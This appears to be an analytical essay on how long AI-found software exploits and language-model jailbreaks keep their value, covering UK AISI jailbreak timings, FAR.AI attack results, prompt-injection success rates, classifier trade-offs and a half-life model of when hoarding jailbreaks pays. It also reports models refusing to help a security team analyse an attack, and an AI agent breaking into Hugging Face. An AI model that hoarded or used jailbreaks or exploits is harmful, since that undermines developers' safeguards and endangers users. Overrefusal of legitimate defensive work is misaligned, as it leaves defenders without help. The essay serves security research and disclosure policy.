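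A discovery in July 2026 suggests that the cheap group already includes some exploits that sell for high prices. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), researcher Adam Kues describes finding a way to take over sites that run WordPress, of which there are more than 500 million, without a password. (RCE, or remote code execution, is running one's own code on someone else's computer.) Kues set OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to work on the code, and it found the flaw and built the exploit in about ten hours.

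Kues puts the cost at $25, his share of a $200 subscription. That doesn't include his expertise or the day he spent working out what the model had done. The $500,000 price is also untested, because he reported the flaw to WordPress and never tried to sell it. Even if the true cost was a hundred times higher and the price a tenth as much, searching for such a flaw would still have been very profitable.

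Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026) concludes that finders now have little reason to hold a flaw while waiting for a broker, because the next AI audit will find it anyway. I agree that they have little reason to wait, but they could just as easily sell the flaw sooner as report it. Buyers would probably then offer less up front and more in later instalments, which would make reporting relatively more attractive.

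There is also evidence that researchers and attackers find the same flaws. Earlier in 2026, Searchlight Cyber used AI to find several serious flaws in cPanel, software for managing websites. Attackers had already been exploiting one of them for two months, according to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026). The RAND data couldn't show this kind of secret rediscovery, but we can't tell from a single case how often it happens.

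An exploit can keep working after it stops being exclusive. When the Internet Governance Project wrote its post, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. AI can write patches too, but in one test about 20% of the best system's patches passed every automated check and were still wrong. People who understand the code have to review the patches, and there are too few of them. An attacker who wants to use a flaw this month may therefore succeed even if ten others know about it, but a broker can no longer sell exclusive access to it.

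Seven years is probably now far too long an estimate for flaws that current AI models can find. The best way to check would be to repeat RAND's study with these models. Researchers could run them on the old software versions and count how many of the exploits still secret in 2016 the models find.

### Jailbreaks take longer to find than they used to

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the longest series of jailbreak measurements. In its biology tests, the time its experts needed to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between two models released six months apart. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the earlier model could be jailbroken using a weakness that was already public, while the later one required a new jailbreak.

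The institute has since published more about hacking. By May 2026 it had got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The chatbot was probably GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for that model, which worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its July release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account.

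Six hours for hacking in 2026 may be a big improvement, even though the 2025 figure was seven hours. The 2025 figure was for biology, which developers defend most heavily, and most other harmful requests took only about 10 minutes that year.

An outsider would probably need longer. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off some defences so that testers could attack the others separately. Someone working from an ordinary account has none of these advantages, and OpenAI may close the account.

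The results also depend heavily on who is attacking and how. FAR.AI tried about 1,500 attacks, mostly based on public jailbreaks, on four leading models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them, while hundreds worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of under $300 per universal jailbreak. FAR.AI deliberately left out attackers who learn from each refusal, which may be why the institute's experts could break GPT-5.6 when FAR.AI's attacks couldn't. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks in two well-defended systems for about $330 and $210, though each took more than 600,000 queries.

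These figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, which affects hoarding differently from how long it lasts. An attacker who can make a new jailbreak in a working day doesn't need a stockpile, because when a better model comes out, they can make a new one for it. Saving an old jailbreak is worthwhile only if making a new one would be much harder by then, or if the attacker has to act on the day of the release. If jailbreaks take longer to find, attackers therefore have more reason to hoard them, even if they last no longer than before.

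### Old jailbreaks fail at some companies and work at others

The most direct evidence about whether jailbreaks still work on a new model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's testers collected attacks that other AI models had written to break earlier GPT models, and GPT-6 Astra refused most of them. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds of testing, so a jailbreak it knows about is unlikely to work on the next release.

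The test has two weaknesses as a guide to how long a finding stays useful. Half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had also used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra had been trained against similar ones. The other half came from a model that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes the result more convincing. The second weakness is that OpenAI ran the test without its safeguard classifiers, which a real attacker would also have to get past.

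Prompt injections may be losing their value even faster. On OpenAI's automated tests of instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material, the attackers' success rate fell 18-fold from one model to the next, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But an agent that reads thousands of messages a day gives an attacker many chances, so even a 0.21% success rate could be enough for some attacks to get through.

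At other companies, old jailbreaks can keep working long after they become public. FAR.AI found that many still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026. In a 2023 study, Shen and colleagues found one that was still highly effective after more than 240 days online. We can't calculate a half-life from either result, because nobody counted the jailbreaks that had stopped working.

These differences between companies fit the earlier point that safeguards depend more on developers' effort than on a model's ability. When UK AISI tested models against attacks from a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted. A single average half-life for all jailbreaks would therefore be misleading, and an attacker would gain more by saving a jailbreak to use against a developer that rarely fixes them.

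Competitions could also show how often two people find the same jailbreak, but none seems to have published this. Biologists use the same kind of data to estimate fish populations. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks, a second finds 30, and 6 are on both lists. The second team has found 30% of the first team's jailbreaks, so if the two worked independently, it has probably found about 30% of all those that exist, which puts the total at about 100. Someone hoarding a jailbreak could then estimate that a team like the second has a 30% chance of finding it. In practice both teams would find the easy ones, so the chance would be lower for a well-hidden jailbreak.

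### A patch, a classifier and a model that nobody can recall

A finding can also lose its value because somebody fixes the problem, and how completely this works depends on what the problem is.

| Problem | Possible response | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Patch | On each device, when its owner installs the patch |
| Jailbreak for a hosted model | New classifier or retraining | For all users at once, unless a variation still works |
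| Jailbreak for an open-weight model | None for copies already released | Never, although better models replace it |
| Dangerous capability | Restrictions and preparation | When defences are good enough, if they ever are |

A software patch is the most complete repair, since it removes the flaw from any device that installs it. But attackers can also learn from the patch where the flaw was. WordPress released its fix for the flaw Kues had discovered on 17 July. Within hours, other people had published working exploits, and by 19 July attackers were using them on a large scale. Automatic updates had protected many sites, but millions were still vulnerable. A site that hadn't been updated was therefore in more danger just after the patch was released than just before, when apparently only Kues and the people he had told knew about the flaw.

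The developer of a hosted model doesn't have this problem, because it can change a classifier for every user at once without announcing the change. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If that's right, how long a jailbreak keeps working depends more on whether anyone reports it than on how hard it is to fix.

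The fix is less complete, though, because a classifier learns to recognise a technique, while the model behind it can still do whatever the technique unlocked. The classifier also blocks some harmless requests, as Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 did. Suppose a model receives 10 million harmless programming requests and 1,000 malicious ones a day. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones would block 990 malicious requests and 50,000 harmless ones each day.

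Some of those users may be in the middle of an emergency. According to Pixee, when an AI agent broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in 2026, the company's security team asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack code, so the team used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Developers set different limits on security work. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accepts a fairly wide range of it that Fable 5 doesn't. That helped Kues find the WordPress flaw before any known attacker did, but it could also have helped an attacker find it.

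Retraining the model may avoid some of the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 did and refuses fewer harmless ones. Some of the trade-off may therefore come from crude safeguards and could shrink as developers improve them.

Developers can't do anything comparable for an open-weight model after its release. They can publish a safer version, but they can't make anyone delete the old one. A jailbreak for such a model therefore works indefinitely, though it has almost no market value. *State of Jailbreaks* describes open-weight models as about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI sees some promise in removing dangerous material from the training data before release, but it is unclear how precisely this works.

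### A dangerous capability has no patch

A report that a model is very good at breaking into computers can only lead people to restrict the model or prepare for what it can do. The developer usually doesn't want to remove the ability, because defenders also use it to find flaws.

OpenAI's response to GPT-6 Astra shows what restriction involves. The company judged that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, limited early use by its own staff, monitored everything the model did with tools, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. In September it released the model to the public with additional safeguards. These measures made misuse harder but left Astra as capable as before.

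Other developers will eventually build models with the same ability, so defenders have limited time to prepare. UK AISI calls the period before attackers can make practical use of a capability the "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use this time to fix software, train staff or write rules. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a rough guide to the buffer's length, since attackers can use open-weight models freely. Epoch AI put that lag at six to seven months for hacking.

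If a developer finds a dangerous capability and says nothing for three months, everyone else loses nearly half of a 6.5-month buffer. The developer may use the time well, for example by securing its own systems, but a hospital or a power company can't prepare for something it hasn't heard about. A jailbreak report, by contrast, only has to reach the developer to be useful.

### The half-life that would make hoarding pay

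Researchers could measure the half-life of jailbreaks without keeping any of them secret. They would attack a version of a model from several months ago, with the safeguards it had then, immediately try every successful jailbreak on the current version, and then report them all. The share that still worked would show how much an attacker would have left today if they had found and saved the same jailbreaks back then. OpenAI's test of old attacks on Astra was close to this, but OpenAI would need to include the classifiers and report how old each attacked version was.

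Such a test would measure survival from one release to the next, which is easy to convert into a half-life. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, or one model every two months on average. If jailbreaks fail only when a new model comes out, a share s of them survives each release, and releases are m months apart, then

half-life = m × ln 2 / −ln s

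With m at two months, the results would mean the following.

| Share that survives each release | Half-life | What it would mean for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 months | Break-even only if AI progress has doubled in speed |
| 63% | 3 months | Break-even at METR's rate of progress since 2023 |
| 79% | 6 months | Waiting gains about 20% |
| 89% | 12 months | Waiting almost doubles the expected value |
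| 98% | About 5 years | Jailbreaks last as long as RAND's exploits did |

The test would have to cover each developer separately, and preferably each subject, because safeguards may improve for biology but not for hacking. It should also exclude jailbreaks that testers had reported to the developer, since hoarded jailbreaks are by definition unreported.

Unless AI progress has sped up a lot, a half-life below three months would favour using or selling a jailbreak quickly. A half-life of a year or more would favour hoarding by any buyer who can wait. For the half-life to be that long, about nine in ten unreported jailbreaks would have to survive each new model.
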